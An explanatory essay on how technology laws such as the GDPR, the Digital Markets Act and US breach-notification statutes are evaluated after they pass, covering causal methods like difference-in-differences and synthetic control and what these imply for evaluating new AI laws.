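# Retrospective evaluation of technology laws and what it implies for AI statutes

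## What it means to evaluate a law after it has passed

Retrospective evaluation is the study of a law after it has begun to apply, to find out whether it met its aims and what else it caused. European officials usually call it ex post evaluation, and American agencies have called such studies look-backs, validation studies or reviews. The law can be a statute passed by a legislature or the more detailed rules that an agency issues under a statute.

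In *Reexamining Regulations* (2007), the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, counted an assessment of an existing rule as a retrospective review if it set out to determine at least one of three things: whether the expected outcomes had come about, whether the agency should keep, amend or rescind the rule, and whether the actual benefits and costs matched the estimates made when the agency issued it.

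An evaluation can produce findings that support different decisions about the same law. A speed limit might cut deaths as promised but add far more travel time than forecast. A food-labelling rule might have changed nothing because nobody inspected the labels, in which case it could make sense to keep the rule and hire inspectors. Evidence about a law's outcomes and burdens informs the decision to keep, change or drop it, but someone still has to judge how much a given benefit is worth.

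The European Commission, the EU's executive, which also proposes its laws, set out five criteria for evaluations in its 2021 guidelines. They are effectiveness (whether the law met its objectives), efficiency (whether the costs were in proportion to the benefits), relevance to current needs, coherence with other laws, and "EU added value", meaning results that member states would not have achieved alone. The Commission also tells evaluators to consider why things happened as well as what happened and, if possible, how much changed.

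### The GDPR and the EU AI Act

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main privacy law. It was adopted on 27 April 2016 and has applied since May 2018. Its full title states two aims: to protect people when others process their personal data, and to let such data move freely. National data protection authorities enforce it and can fine a company up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

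France's data protection authority, CNIL, defended assessing the GDPR in economic terms in *GDPR* (2025), a concept paper for an academic event. It was answering the objection, which some people hold, that a law protecting a fundamental right shouldn't be assessed that way. CNIL argued that people with data rights are also consumers, whose welfare can rise or fall, and that companies have rights too, such as the freedom to run a business, which regulators must balance against privacy. That seems right, but economic assessment is difficult in practice because companies know roughly what they spend on compliance, while nobody records the intrusions that a law prevented. GAO raised the same concern about regulation in general, noting that benefits may be harder to estimate than costs.

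The EU AI Act of 13 June 2024 sets common rules for artificial intelligence across the EU. It bans a few uses, imposes safety and documentation duties for systems it classes as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants, and adds separate duties for developers of general-purpose models. The duties start in stages, and those for high-risk systems do not apply yet, so much of what an evaluator would want to measure has not happened.

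### Forecasts made before a law

Before a law is adopted, officials prepare an impact assessment, which forecasts its benefits and costs. GAO's question about estimates links this forecast to the later evaluation. GAO pointed to studies of a market-based US programme against acid rain, which found that cutting emissions had cost less than initially estimated. The Commission apparently made the opposite error with the GDPR. Bassini, Maggiolino and de Streel (2025) concluded in *Better Law-Making and Evaluation for the EU Digital Rulebook* that it had significantly underestimated compliance costs, particularly for small and medium-sized firms.

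A good forecast also sets out how the law is supposed to work, step by step, which gives a later evaluator something to test. The European Commission did this for the Digital Markets Act (DMA), a 2022 EU law that binds the largest online platforms. It reasoned that the rules would curb unfair practices and open up markets, which would increase competition and research spending, leading to innovation and then to growth and jobs. Bassini and colleagues find the aims reasonable but doubt several of the steps. Economists still dispute whether more competition produces more innovation. The Commission's economic model showed that output and employment might rise if research spending rose, but not that the law would raise research spending. Amazon, Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, all bound by the DMA, were among the organisations that gave support or input to the project. The authors alone are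 responsible for the text, but readers may want to keep those backers in mind where the paper stresses costs.

Comparing results with forecasts is also difficult because the forecast often describes a different version of the law. The European Parliament and the Council, where the member states' governments sit, can amend a Commission proposal heavily before they adopt it. According to the European Commission's *A Simpler, Clearer and Better Enforced EU Rulebook* (2026), the two institutions do not in practice assess the effects of their own substantial amendments; Parliament used to do so sometimes, and the Council never has. An evaluator who finds that costs exceeded the estimate has to work out whether the Commission forecast badly or the legislators changed the law afterwards.

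Evaluators sometimes have no proper forecast to compare a law's results with. In 2025 the European Commission proposed a series of "omnibus" packages, each amending several laws at once. In *Deregulating Better Regulation* (Verfassungsblog, 2026), Alberto Alemanno objects that the Commission did this under urgency procedures, without standard impact assessments or public consultation. The Commission has since promised impact assessments for more of its proposals. For the most urgent ones, it has promised at least a staff document that defines the problem and assesses the key impacts, published no more than three months after the proposal. Alemanno regards this as turning the shortcut into a rule. Even a late and thin forecast is more useful to a later evaluator than none, but staff who write one after the proposal are more likely to defend the proposal than to test it.

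### From duty to outcome

An example shows what an evaluator has to trace. Suppose a state wants hospitals to miss fewer lung tumours, so it passes a law about AI software that reads chest scans. The law requires a hospital that uses such software to send the state health authority an incident report (a notice that an AI system caused, or nearly caused, serious harm) within 30 days of discovering a missed tumour. The authority studies the reports and warns all hospitals about software that fails in a particular way.

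For this to work, the duty has to cover the right software and the hospitals have to comply. Compliance has to lead to outputs, which are the activity a law produces, such as reports filed, warnings sent or fines issued. Those outputs have to bring about the outcome, which is the change the legislature wanted, in this case fewer missed tumours.

The statute may define its duty so narrowly that every hospital complies and nothing improves. For example, if it covers only software that "issues a diagnosis", a vendor can avoid it by selling a product that only highlights suspicious regions for a radiologist.

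Hospitals may also ignore a sound reporting duty because filing takes time and no one checks. The enforcement gap is the difference between what a law requires and what regulators enforce and firms do. CNIL suggests that this gap may have to be measured sector by sector before anyone can fully account for the GDPR's economic effects. It also argues that a country cannot have weak enforcement and high compliance costs at the same time. This is roughly right for a single firm, since a firm that ignores a duty spends nothing on complying with it. But it is too strong for a whole country, where large hospitals could spend heavily on reporting while small ones never file.

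Suppose the hospitals do file 400 reports in a year. The authority will produce few useful warnings if it has two people to read them, or if most reports are one line long. The number of reports is also a poor guide to safety, because a rise from 200 to 400 could mean that the software got worse or that hospitals reported problems more honestly.

Finally, the warnings may go out but have no effect on patients, perhaps because hospitals are locked into long contracts with their vendors, or because most missed tumours result from old scanners rather than software. An annual report that lists filings and warnings would still make the law appear to be working.

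An outcome can change for reasons other than the law. Suppose hospitals missed 50 of every 1,000 tumours in the year before the law applied and 40 two years later. The first figure is the baseline, a measurement of the problem taken before the law applies, and the second is hard to interpret without it. But the main vendor may have released better software in the meantime, so the evaluator also needs the counterfactual, the number of tumours hospitals would have missed without the law. If that number is 42 per 1,000, the law accounts for two of the ten fewer misses and the new software for the other eight.

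No one can observe the 42, so researchers have to estimate it, often by difference-in-differences, which takes the change among those a law covers and subtracts the change among a comparison group it does not cover. Hospitals in a neighbouring state could serve as the comparison group, as long as the law does not affect them. But if the state's warnings push the vendor to fix its product everywhere, the neighbouring hospitals improve too, and the subtraction makes a useful law look ineffective. An effect on people or firms outside a law's scope is called a spillover. CNIL notes the same difficulty with the GDPR, which has influenced companies and legislators far beyond Europe.

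### Review clauses and sunset clauses

Legislatures have two main ways of writing a future check into a law. One is a review clause, which orders a named body to report on the law by a set date. The law stays in force whatever the report finds, even if the report is late. Bassini and colleagues describe such clauses as the norm in EU legislation, where the Commission generally has to evaluate a law three or four years after it enters into force and periodically after that. Legislators sometimes add an issue they fought over in the negotiations, as they did in the DMA with whether social networks should have to interoperate.

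A sunset clause makes a law, or part of it, expire on a set date unless the legislature renews it. The European Commission said in April 2026 that it would use such clauses "where appropriate", together with well-timed monitoring and evaluation clauses, so that outdated laws do not remain in force.

If the chest-scan law contains only a review clause, it stays in force until critics find a majority to change it, even if the review is damning. With a sunset clause, the law expires unless its supporters find a majority to renew it. Neither clause guarantees good evidence. A sunset date forces a vote even if no one has studied the law, which is presumably why the Commission wants to pair it with an evaluation.

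Reviews can also begin without a clause in the law under review. GAO distinguishes mandated reviews, which a statute or executive directive requires, from discretionary reviews, which an agency starts on its own initiative, for instance after an accident or a petition from industry. The US Regulatory Flexibility Act mandates reviews by requiring agencies to re-examine within ten years any rule that significantly affects a substantial number of small businesses and other small entities. The European Commission follows an "evaluate first" principle, under which an evaluation should precede any revision of a law, whether or not the law requires one.

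### Who does the evaluating

The body that runs a law is usually the one that evaluates it. US agencies review their own rules. In the EU, the Commission department responsible for a law leads its evaluation, and a Regulatory Scrutiny Board then checks the quality. Bruegel, a Brussels think tank, describes this check as independent. Bassini and colleagues are less sure, because the Board is part of the Commission. They see a conflict of interest wherever the Commission also enforces the law, as it does with the whole of the DMA, since a poor result would reflect badly on its own work. They argue that hiring consultants does not remove the conflict, because the consultants will want the next contract.

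These insiders do have advantages, because they hold the complaint files and inspection records and know which parts of a law their staff quietly stopped applying. Outsiders have to ask for such material, and audit offices such as GAO have the authority to do so. For its 2007 report, GAO examined nine agencies through documents, interviews and a structured questionnaire, and looked in more detail at a sample of their reviews. The European Court of Auditors mainly audits the EU's finances but sometimes carries out performance audits of EU policies, and Bassini and colleagues propose that it evaluate the EU's platform laws. They also suggest a panel of independent experts chosen by Parliament and the Council.

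Academics are the freest evaluators, but they tend to study what they can get data on. CNIL observes that most research on the economic effects of the GDPR comes from marketing scholars and concerns digital business or online advertising, which the law burdens most, so their cost figures would overstate the burden on a factory or a shop. CNIL also holds that a valid assessment needs independent and impartial assessors. It does not fully meet this condition because it enforces the GDPR itself, which may be one reason it raised these questions at an academic event.

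### Why AI laws raise the question now

Legislatures are adopting AI laws faster than anyone can evaluate them. In July 2026 the governor of Illinois signed one that requires large AI developers to disclose risks and undergo independent audits, according to NewsTalk 600 KCOL's *IL Governor Pritzker Signs Artificial Intelligence Safety Law* (2026). Evaluators will be able to count these outputs within a year or two, but the count won't show whether anyone is safer.

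Timing an evaluation is harder for AI than for most subjects. CNIL lists maturity, meaning that the policy has reached its full effect, among the conditions of a valid evaluation. This is a reason to wait, and the three or four years usual in EU law leave some room to do so. However, AI developers replace their leading models within months, so an evaluator with three years of data would be describing systems that few people still use. An early review avoids this problem but may come before firms have complied or regulators have brought a case. Bassini and colleagues adopt the OECD's advice to abandon the "regulate and forget" mindset and evaluate in repeated rounds, each building on the last and correcting its mistakes. Repeated rounds would help, provided someone collects the same measurements throughout.

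Some AI laws do not last long enough to be evaluated even once. Colorado passed a broad AI Act in 2024, due to apply from February 2026. In 2025 the legislature postponed it to the end of June 2026, and on 14 May 2026 the state repealed and replaced it, as reported in LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026). According to Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026), the replacement is narrower and takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the original was never implemented. When legislators replaced the 2024 law, they had forecasts, lobbying and the experience of firms preparing to comply, but no evidence of its effects, and nobody will be able to find out whether it would have worked.

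## How researchers estimate what a law caused

To estimate what a law caused, researchers compare what happened with what would have happened without it. They can't observe this second outcome, called the counterfactual, so they estimate it from things they can observe, such as other states, earlier years or firms that the law barely touches. People often judge a law by whether the problem it addressed has gone away. For example, all US states now have breach-notification laws, which require organisations to tell people when a data breach exposes their personal information. Kesari (2024) notes in *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?* that scholars often doubt these laws because breaches keep happening. Kesari prefers to ask whether there is less identity theft than there would have been without the laws.

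### Difference-in-differences

The best-known method takes its counterfactual from a group outside the law:

effect = (covered after − covered before) − (uncovered after − uncovered before)

The second bracket is an estimate of how much the covered group would have changed without the law. We can return to the imaginary law on chest-scan software, this time adding invented figures for the neighbouring state.

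| Missed tumours per 1,000 (invented) | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| State with the law | 50 | 40 | −10 |
| Neighbouring state | 54 | 46 | −8 |
| Estimated effect of the law | | | −2 |

The neighbour started from a worse position, but this doesn't affect the estimate because the method uses only the changes. If the covered state had improved by eight without the law, as its neighbour did, it would have reached the earlier figure of 42, so the law's estimated effect is an improvement of two. A simple before-and-after comparison would have given an estimate of ten, and comparing the two states in the final year alone would have given six.

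The spillover described earlier, in which the vendor fixes its software everywhere, would shrink this estimate. If the fix prevents one missed tumour per 1,000 in the neighbouring state, that state ends at 45 instead of 46, its change becomes −9, and the estimate becomes −10 − (−9) = −1. The law still prevents two misses per 1,000 in the state that passed it, so the estimate is only half the law's effect there. If the fix helped both states equally, the estimate would be zero.

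The bias is always as large as the effect on the comparison group, and it can also make a law look better than it is. If the vendor moved its best engineers to the covered state and the neighbour ended at 47, the estimate would be −3.

Kesari uses two real states only to illustrate the arithmetic. Colorado, which had a breach-notification law, went from 92.5 identity-theft reports per 100,000 people in 2006 to 89 in 2007. New Mexico, which had no such law, went from 83 to 87.5. Colorado's rate fell by 3.5 while New Mexico's rose by 4.5, so the estimated effect is eight fewer reports per 100,000. An estimate from a single pair of states can be fragile. More than half of this one comes from New Mexico's rise, so another comparison state could have given a very different answer. Colorado's law also took effect in 2006, so the "before" year includes some time under the law.

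The method depends on two assumptions. The first, called parallel trends, is that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the law. The second is that the law does not affect the comparison group. Johnson (2023) calls this the stable unit treatment value assumption in *Economic research on privacy regulation*, a review of the economic literature on the GDPR.

Researchers usually check the parallel trends assumption by looking at whether the groups' outcomes changed at similar rates before the law. This check is useful but not conclusive, because the assumption is about the years after the law. If the neighbouring hospitals bought new scanners in the month the law took effect, the estimate would be wrong even if the earlier trends matched perfectly.

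### Other ways to build a counterfactual

An interrupted time series needs no comparison group. The researcher fits a trend to the period before the law, extends it past the start date and attributes any departure from it to the law. Johnson describes Peukert and colleagues as using essentially this method to study websites' use of outside technology vendors, such as advertising and analytics companies. The design fails if something else changed at about the same time, or if the trend would have changed anyway, and both become more likely the further the researcher extends the trend. In similar work, Johnson and co-authors had no earlier trend to extend, so they compared levels before and after the GDPR and relied mainly on the short-run difference.

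Researchers can also compare firms with themselves a year earlier, as Johnson and co-authors did with website traffic. For example, they can compare the change between April and June 2018 with the change between April and June 2017. This removes seasonal swings, and Johnson argues that it also rules out spillovers because the comparison year came before the law. That is a little too strong for the GDPR, since the EU adopted it in April 2016 and some firms may already have been adjusting in 2017. The design also fails if the two years would have differed even without the law.

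When a law covers almost everyone, it may still affect some much more than others, so researchers can compare the two groups. Chen and colleagues, whom Johnson also reviews, compared industries by the share of their output that they sell to EU countries, and Yuan and Li compared EU hospitals that depend heavily on data with hospitals that depend on it less. The comparison is misleading if the more exposed group was already following a different trend, as data-heavy businesses could easily have been. It also measures only the difference between the law's effects on the two groups. If a law cost heavily exposed firms 5% of their sales and lightly exposed firms 2% (invented figures), the comparison would show 3 percentage points.

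Synthetic control is useful when no single comparison group follows a parallel trend. The researcher builds a comparison group from a weighted average of several places without the law. For Massachusetts, 60% of one state's identity-theft rate plus 40% of another's might closely track the state's actual rate for years before the law. The difference between the actual rate and this weighted average after the law is the estimated effect.

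Kesari, who uses a version of this method, says it requires a very close match before the law, which takes many earlier observations, and enough places without the law for comparison. Kesari had to leave out California's 2003 law because it had fewer than five years of earlier data, and late adopters such as Alabama and South Dakota because hardly any states without a law remained. Weighting also does not remove spillovers, because a law that affects the comparison states affects their weighted average too.

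A field experiment avoids these problems by assigning people to groups at random. Godinho de Matos and Adjerid ran one with a telecoms company on customers' consent to the use of their data. It included 33,629 households, according to Li, Li and colleagues (2023) in *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR's (In-)Effectiveness*. Random assignment makes the comparison between the groups credible, but the result concerns one company's customers and one part of the GDPR. Researchers can't randomly assign the whole regulation across Europe, so an experiment of this kind misses the law's effects on competitors, prices and the market as a whole.

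### Why the GDPR is so hard to study

Johnson sees three main obstacles to measuring the GDPR's effects: the lack of a clean comparison group, uneven compliance and enforcement, and the law's effect on the data that researchers use.

The GDPR began to apply in May 2018, on the same day in all 28 countries then in the EU, and it also covers Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. Any later economic shock particular to Europe can therefore look like an effect of the law. Other countries are an imperfect comparison because the law affected firms there too. A Canadian online shop that ships to EU customers has to comply, and some international firms extended their new procedures to all their customers because that was cheaper than running two systems.

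How serious this is depends on the subject. Aridor and colleagues studied travel websites, which have separate versions for different countries. They chose comparison sites from other northern-hemisphere countries, where demand for travel follows the same seasons, which seems reasonable. Jia and colleagues had a harder task because they studied investment in technology start-ups and mainly used the United States as the comparison. Capital moves freely between Europe and the United States, and if investors moved money from European start-ups to American ones, the subtraction would count it twice, once as a European loss and once as an American gain.

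The start date of the law's effects is also uncertain. Firms could begin spending on compliance when the EU adopted the law in 2016, at the 2018 deadline, or later. Early compliance makes the change in May 2018 smaller than the law's full effect.

Even a perfect comparison would measure only the effect of the GDPR as firms and regulators applied it. In surveys that Johnson cites, most firms said they were not compliant when the deadline arrived. Regulators repeatedly criticised websites and their advertising vendors but did not fine any of them until the end of 2020. Johnson thinks strict compliance could have cost some of these businesses more than the maximum fine. Enforcement also differs by country. By September 2022, Spain had issued 496 of the publicly listed fines and Germany 115. Several studies found that websites dropped outside vendors in May 2018 and took them back within months.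 Researchers cannot infer from this behaviour what the GDPR would do if everyone obeyed it.

The GDPR also removes some of the data needed to measure its effects. Many firms need a person's consent to collect data, and people who refuse disappear from the records. Adobe's analytics software recorded about 12% less activity on client websites after the GDPR. This drop combines visits that no longer happened with visits Adobe could no longer record, and Goldberg and colleagues could only put bounds on how much each contributed. The people who remain in the data also differ from those who leave. Aridor and colleagues found that consenting users of travel sites had longer search histories than the average user before the law, partly because people who used to delete their cookies had each been counted as several users with short histories.

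Some researchers use company accounts, which the GDPR does not restrict. Others use panels of volunteers who agree to have their browsing tracked, but these volunteers presumably care less about privacy than most people, which is a problem when studying a privacy law.

CNIL's 2025 paper discusses the obstacles Johnson identified, but its condition that a law be mature before it is evaluated conflicts with the methods. Estimates are most credible just after a law takes effect, before other events can affect the results, whereas GDPR fines and court rulings have accumulated over years. CNIL asked the academics at its event what the right time frame would be but did not propose one.

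It also warns against attributing to a law the effects of what large companies did in its name. It gives the example of a study of mobile apps by Janssen and colleagues, whose results, in its view, reflect how Google managed its own app store. The warning is fair, but if Google acted because of the GDPR, its actions are arguably among the law's effects.

CNIL thinks evaluators should be independent and submit their work to academic and public debate. It suggests combining studies of many sectors to correct for the concentration of research on online advertising. It concedes that the results cannot simply be added up, because a loss in one sector may be a gain in another, and it considers the GDPR's effect on overall economic growth impossible to measure for now. Li and colleagues, who reviewed 125 empirical studies of EU data protection law, likewise found that researchers often drew general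 conclusions from a single sector. Most of the evidence came from surveys, interviews or public material such as privacy policies, because these are easy to collect. They also found that researchers had done little to measure whether the GDPR met its stated objectives.

### A law that starts at different times

Researchers have a much better chance of isolating a law's effect when different places adopt similar laws in different years. California's breach-notification law took effect in 2003. Eight states followed in 2005, 19 in 2006 and 17 over the next three years, which left five without a law at the end of 2009. Researchers can compare states that have a law with states that don't yet have one, and a shock that hits the whole country in one year cancels out of the comparison.

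In *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?*, Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011) used this pattern to estimate that the laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by 6.1% on average. They used complaints to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency.

In a working version of the article, Romanosky and colleagues divided 2002 to 2009 into 16 half-years, for a total of 800 observations across 50 states. They used a regression to give each state its own constant level of identity theft and each half-year its own national level, then measured how much a state departed from these once its law applied. They also adjusted for population, income, unemployment, reports of other fraud, and other laws that might prevent identity theft, such as laws letting people freeze their credit reports.

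The design would give misleading results if states passed laws because identity theft was surging, since a surge may subside without any law. Romanosky and colleagues found no sign that states with more identity theft passed their laws sooner or faster. Joe Simitian, who co-introduced the California bill, credited its passage partly to a spelling error and an unrelated concern with digital signatures. The timing therefore looks fairly arbitrary, as the method requires.

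### Why a duty to report breaches raises the count

Counting breaches would have been a more direct way to test whether the laws make firms protect data better, which is one of their purposes, but the laws also affect how many breaches are recorded. A firm can keep a breach to itself before a law applies and must disclose it afterwards, so the count can rise even if security is improving. Avanzi, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *On the evolution of data breach reporting patterns and frequency*, call the ratio of breaches reported to breaches that occur the "reporting propensity". If a law raised it from 20% to 60%, the number of reported breaches would triple even if the number that occurred stayed the same.

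State rules also differ. In 2021, 14 of the 54 US states and territories with breach notification laws required firms to report every notifiable breach to the state attorney general, seven required it only when a breach affected more than 1,000 residents, and 17 did not require it at all. Avanzi and colleagues therefore use only notices filed with attorneys general in eight states, where the rules stayed fairly constant. They find that breaches were roughly stable until 2020 and then increased. This trend is more reliable, but researchers cannot use it to estimate the effect of the reporting duty, because the records begin with the duty and there is no earlier baseline.

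Victims file identity-theft complaints themselves, so requiring firms to report breaches does not directly increase the number of complaints. It could do so indirectly if a letter about a breach prompts people to check their accounts and complain. Romanosky and colleagues tried to control for this by counting mentions of "identity theft" in two newspapers in each state, and their result held.

### How far to trust the 6.1%

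The estimate changed as the study developed. Romanosky and colleagues presented an early version at a workshop in 2008, and Schneier's *State Data Breach Notification Laws* reported its result, based on data up to 2007, as a 2% reduction. The later working version gives 5.7%, or about 13,600 complaints a year at the average level for the period, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.7% to 9.8%. When the researchers used the rate per 100,000 people instead of the logarithm of the total, the estimate fell to about 4% and was only marginally significant. The effect looks real but modest in this analysis, and its size depends on technical choices.

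The percentage is also easy to misread. The authors call it a fall in identity theft caused by breaches, but the regression in the working version uses all reported identity theft. According to the published abstract, breaches cause at most about 35% of known cases. If the laws reduced only those cases, a 5.7% fall in the total means that breach-related theft fell by at least 16%. That is a large effect to expect from notification letters, since many people don't act on them. In a survey cited in the working version, 44% of identity-theft victims had ignored their letters, and fewer than 10% of those notified after a breach at the data broker ChoicePoint took up free credit monitoring. Better security at firms could explain part of a fall that large.

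Spillovers would push the estimate the other way. A firm has to follow the law of the state where each affected customer lives, so a national retailer with customers in California had reason to protect everyone's data from 2003 on. That would help people in states without a law and make the laws look weaker than they are, as in the hospital example. Romanosky and colleagues tested whether the effect shrank as more states adopted laws and found nothing significant. Kesari still suspects it shrank, and points to Texas and Florida as late adopters where reports rose. But Romanosky and colleagues list both states among the 2005 adopters, the first group after California, so they are weak evidence for that argument.

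Economists have since found a flaw in the type of regression Romanosky and colleagues used. The regression sometimes compares states that have just adopted a law with states that adopted one earlier, where the law's effect may still be changing. Suppose a law cuts identity theft by two cases per 100,000 in its first year and by six in its second. State A adopts it in 2005 and state B in 2006. From 2005 to 2006, the law lowers theft by two in B and by a further four in A, so comparing B with A makes it look as if the law raised theft by two. Newer methods leave out such comparisons.

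In *How Different are Different Differences-in-Differences?*, Hull (2026) compared older and newer difference-in-differences methods by re-estimating 1,430 results from 116 economics papers, with AI agents doing most of the replication work. The two sets of methods gave effects with opposite signs in 12.0% to 14.9% of comparisons. Much of this difference was noise, and Hull estimates the chance of a statistically significant result with the wrong sign at 0.7% to 2.4%.

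Proserpio (2026), in *Do Modern Difference-in-Differences Estimators Change Published Findings in Business Research?*, applied the same procedure to business-school journals and found more disagreement, with the sign changing in 18.0% to 25.1% of comparisons. Both samples exclude studies that, like the breach study, adjust for conditions that change over time, such as unemployment. Proserpio separately checked 12 papers that made such adjustments, and one of the newer methods reversed the sign in only 3% of comparisons. This makes it unlikely that the flaw produced the breach result. Such checks depend on published data, and Proserpio found usable data for only 41 of the 92 papers with a suitable design.

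Kesari's synthetic-control study is a more direct check, since it covers the same laws with a different method and data up to 2020. It estimates that the basic duty to notify consumers reduced identity-theft reports by 5.55%, close to the earlier estimate. Yet Kesari later writes that there is little evidence this duty had any effect, perhaps because results varied so much between states. Requiring firms to notify a state regulator as well reduced reports by an estimated 9.58%. Denying firms an exemption for breaches they judged low-risk was associated with a 4.91% increase. Kesari considers whether more notices led more people to report identity theft, but doubts it.

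By contrast, Greenwood and Vaaler (2023), in *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?*, find no decrease in the number or size of breaches after states adopted the laws, and no later decrease in misuse of the data. The breach result is hard to interpret because better reporting could hide a real fall. The misuse result is a more serious challenge, and Kesari notes that they also found no effect on identity-theft reports. Kesari attributes most of the disagreement to differences in main outcome and method, but a difference in outcome cannot explain the disagreement over identity-theft reports, which both studies examined. The basic duty to notify consumers probably reduced reported identity theft by a few percent, but these studies do not rule out that it had no effect.

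## Whether the GDPR improved privacy

The GDPR's first aim is to protect people when others process their personal data. The law sets no target for judging whether it has succeeded, and it doesn't ban online tracking, which remains legal if the person consents or the company has another legal ground. Researchers therefore need a stand-in for privacy, and many of them count trackers. A tracker is software from an outside company that a website includes for purposes such as showing ads or measuring its audience, and that also collects data about visitors. Anyone with the right software can see a browser contacting these companies, but it is much harder to see what an employer or a data broker does with personal data.

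Counting trackers is an imperfect measure of privacy. One tracker that builds detailed profiles may intrude more than ten that count page views, and a tracker a visitor has freely accepted is not a failure of the law. The count also misses other changes, such as firms storing less data. But many public verdicts on the GDPR have rested on weaker evidence. Li and colleagues, whose review covers research published from 1995 to March 2022, criticise evaluators and journalists for relying on numbers of cases and fines, which are outputs, or on surveys of public awareness. Their search excluded work available only as a preprint and ended before most of the studies below appeared.

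### Fewer trackers than expected, but more than before

In *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Tracking*, Miller, Lukic and Skiera (2024) used difference-in-differences to compare website publishers covered by the law with publishers that were not. They followed both groups from May 2017 to December 2019 and stopped there because a Californian privacy law took effect the next month. They counted a publisher as covered if its web address had an EU country code, such as .de, or if it had more visitors from the EU than from elsewhere. Their data came from WhoTracks.me, which collects reports from users of privacy tools such as the browser extension Ghostery.

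| Average trackers per publisher | Before the GDPR | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered publishers | 16.6 | 22.8 | +6.2 |
| Uncovered publishers | 9.3 | 19.4 | +10.1 |
| Estimated effect of the law | | | −3.9 |

If the covered publishers had added 10.1 trackers, as the others did, they would have ended with 26.7. They ended with about four fewer (95% confidence interval 0.8 to 7.1), a reduction of 14.79%.

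This result rests on 294 publishers, of which only 67 were covered by the GDPR. The journal version, published under the same title (Miller, Lukic and Skiera, 2026), gives the same total. Miller's (2025) summary for the business school HEC Paris, *Did EU Data Laws Really Rein in Online Tracking?*, instead describes a sample of 29,735 websites. The researchers used that larger sample only as a check, and in it the law reduced trackers by about one per site, not four. The increase in trackers was 39% smaller on EU sites, not 14.8% smaller as the summary states. The 14.8% is how far the final number of trackers fell below the number expected without the law.

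The larger sample includes sites that entered or left the data, so it is probably closer to the ordinary web than the 294 sites that appeared in every month. Miller and colleagues ran several other checks, such as classifying publishers by server location or using synthetic control to build the comparison group. All of them showed a reduction in trackers, with estimates ranging from 0.8 to 5.3 per publisher.

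The size of the effect also depends on what one assumes would have happened without the law. The main estimate assumes that covered publishers would have added the same number of trackers as uncovered ones. If their tracker counts had instead grown by the same percentage, they would have ended with about 35 trackers. When the researchers used logarithms to compare percentage changes, they estimated a reduction equivalent to almost 40%. The uncovered sites also began with far fewer trackers and may have been catching up, which would look like an effect of the law whether changes were measured in numbers or percentages. The researchers tested for different trends before the GDPR and concluded that the groups had probably been moving in parallel, but they had only a year of earlier data.

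More than half of the estimated effect came from trackers that collect and share personally identifiable data, which fell by 2.2 per publisher relative to the comparison group. This is the study's best sign that the law worked as intended. But the classification depends on what tracker companies disclosed in their privacy policies, and the researchers found no match for about a quarter of the trackers. The law also seems to have removed about one tracker per publisher of a kind that websites need to function, such as tools that deliver images and code. These generally don't require consent, so removing them did little for privacy.

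Miller and colleagues found that non-essential trackers fell by 2.8 per publisher. Analytics and social-media trackers account for 1.1 of this, which leaves 1.7 for advertising and five much smaller categories. Advertising trackers therefore probably fell somewhat, but the study found no significant change because their numbers vary too much between publishers for this sample to confirm a reduction. News publishers, which use about 29 trackers each, also showed no significant reduction, but the sample contains few of them.

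### Why earlier studies found a rebound

A lasting reduction seems to conflict with earlier studies, which found a rebound within months of May 2018. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, scanned more than 27,000 popular websites 14 times between 23 May and early December 2018, using a connection that made them appear to be in France. The average site used 14.5 outside technology vendors just before the GDPR applied and 12.4 a week later, a fall of about 15%. Three-quarters of that fall happened within days of the deadline, which makes causes other than the GDPR unlikely. By the end of the year, the average had returned to its original level.

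The law could have had a lasting effect even if the number of trackers returned to its old level. Suppose a website has 15 trackers and would have 18 a year later without the law. If it drops three in May and later adds three, it ends with 15. A before-and-after comparison shows no change, although the law has kept three trackers off the site. Johnson and colleagues could not determine how many trackers websites would have had without the law, because they had no clean comparison group.

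They do offer a rough estimate. Vendor use had grown by 6% in the year before the GDPR, and at that pace the average site would have had about 15 vendors at the end of 2018 instead of 14.6. That implies a lasting reduction of around 3%, much less than the later estimate of 14.79%. Part of the difference may come from what the researchers counted. The scanning software opened each homepage without clicking anything, whereas WhoTracks.me records what real people encounter, including after they accept cookies. Miller and colleagues also followed sites for another year, while the number of trackers on uncovered sites kept increasing. In 2018, the number of trackers on their covered publishers' sites followed a similar pattern, dipping slightly around May and rising by the end of the year.

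The number of advertising vendors per site also recovered only partly. Johnson and colleagues found that it fell by 24% in the first week after the GDPR took effect and was still 6% below its old level at the end of 2018. This is further evidence that the GDPR affected advertising trackers.

Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues (2022), in *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance*, followed 110,706 websites from a year before the GDPR to six months after it. They counted the sites' requests to outside companies and, separately, requests that came back with a cookie, a small file that typically identifies a visitor's browser. On EU websites with EU audiences, requests fell by 7.6% when the law took effect, and requests with cookies fell by 10.4%. Total requests soon began rising again, but requests with cookies stayed lower. This fits the later finding that the GDPR mainly reduced trackers that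 share personal data. The GDPR is probably not the only cause of the lasting drop, since cookies fell again in October 2018, at about the time the Safari and Firefox browsers began blocking more of them.

Websites outside the EU with no EU audience also cut their requests, by 2.2%, even though the law does not apply to them. If this was a spillover, using those sites as a comparison group would shrink the estimated effect from 7.6% to about 5.4%. Johnson and colleagues add that this study's data show what a US visitor would see, so the fall for European visitors may have been larger.

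### The same websites from ten countries

A visitor's location still makes a large difference to how much websites track them. In *Global Web, Local Privacy?*, Yu, Yin and Zimmeck (2026) visited the same 525 globally popular websites from servers in ten countries and counted each site's connections to known trackers over 60 seconds. The 420 sites that loaded in every country averaged 4.8 connections when visited from Germany and Spain, 50.5% fewer than the 9.7 from the other eight countries. California had the highest average, at 11.7, and Germany the lowest, at 4.2.

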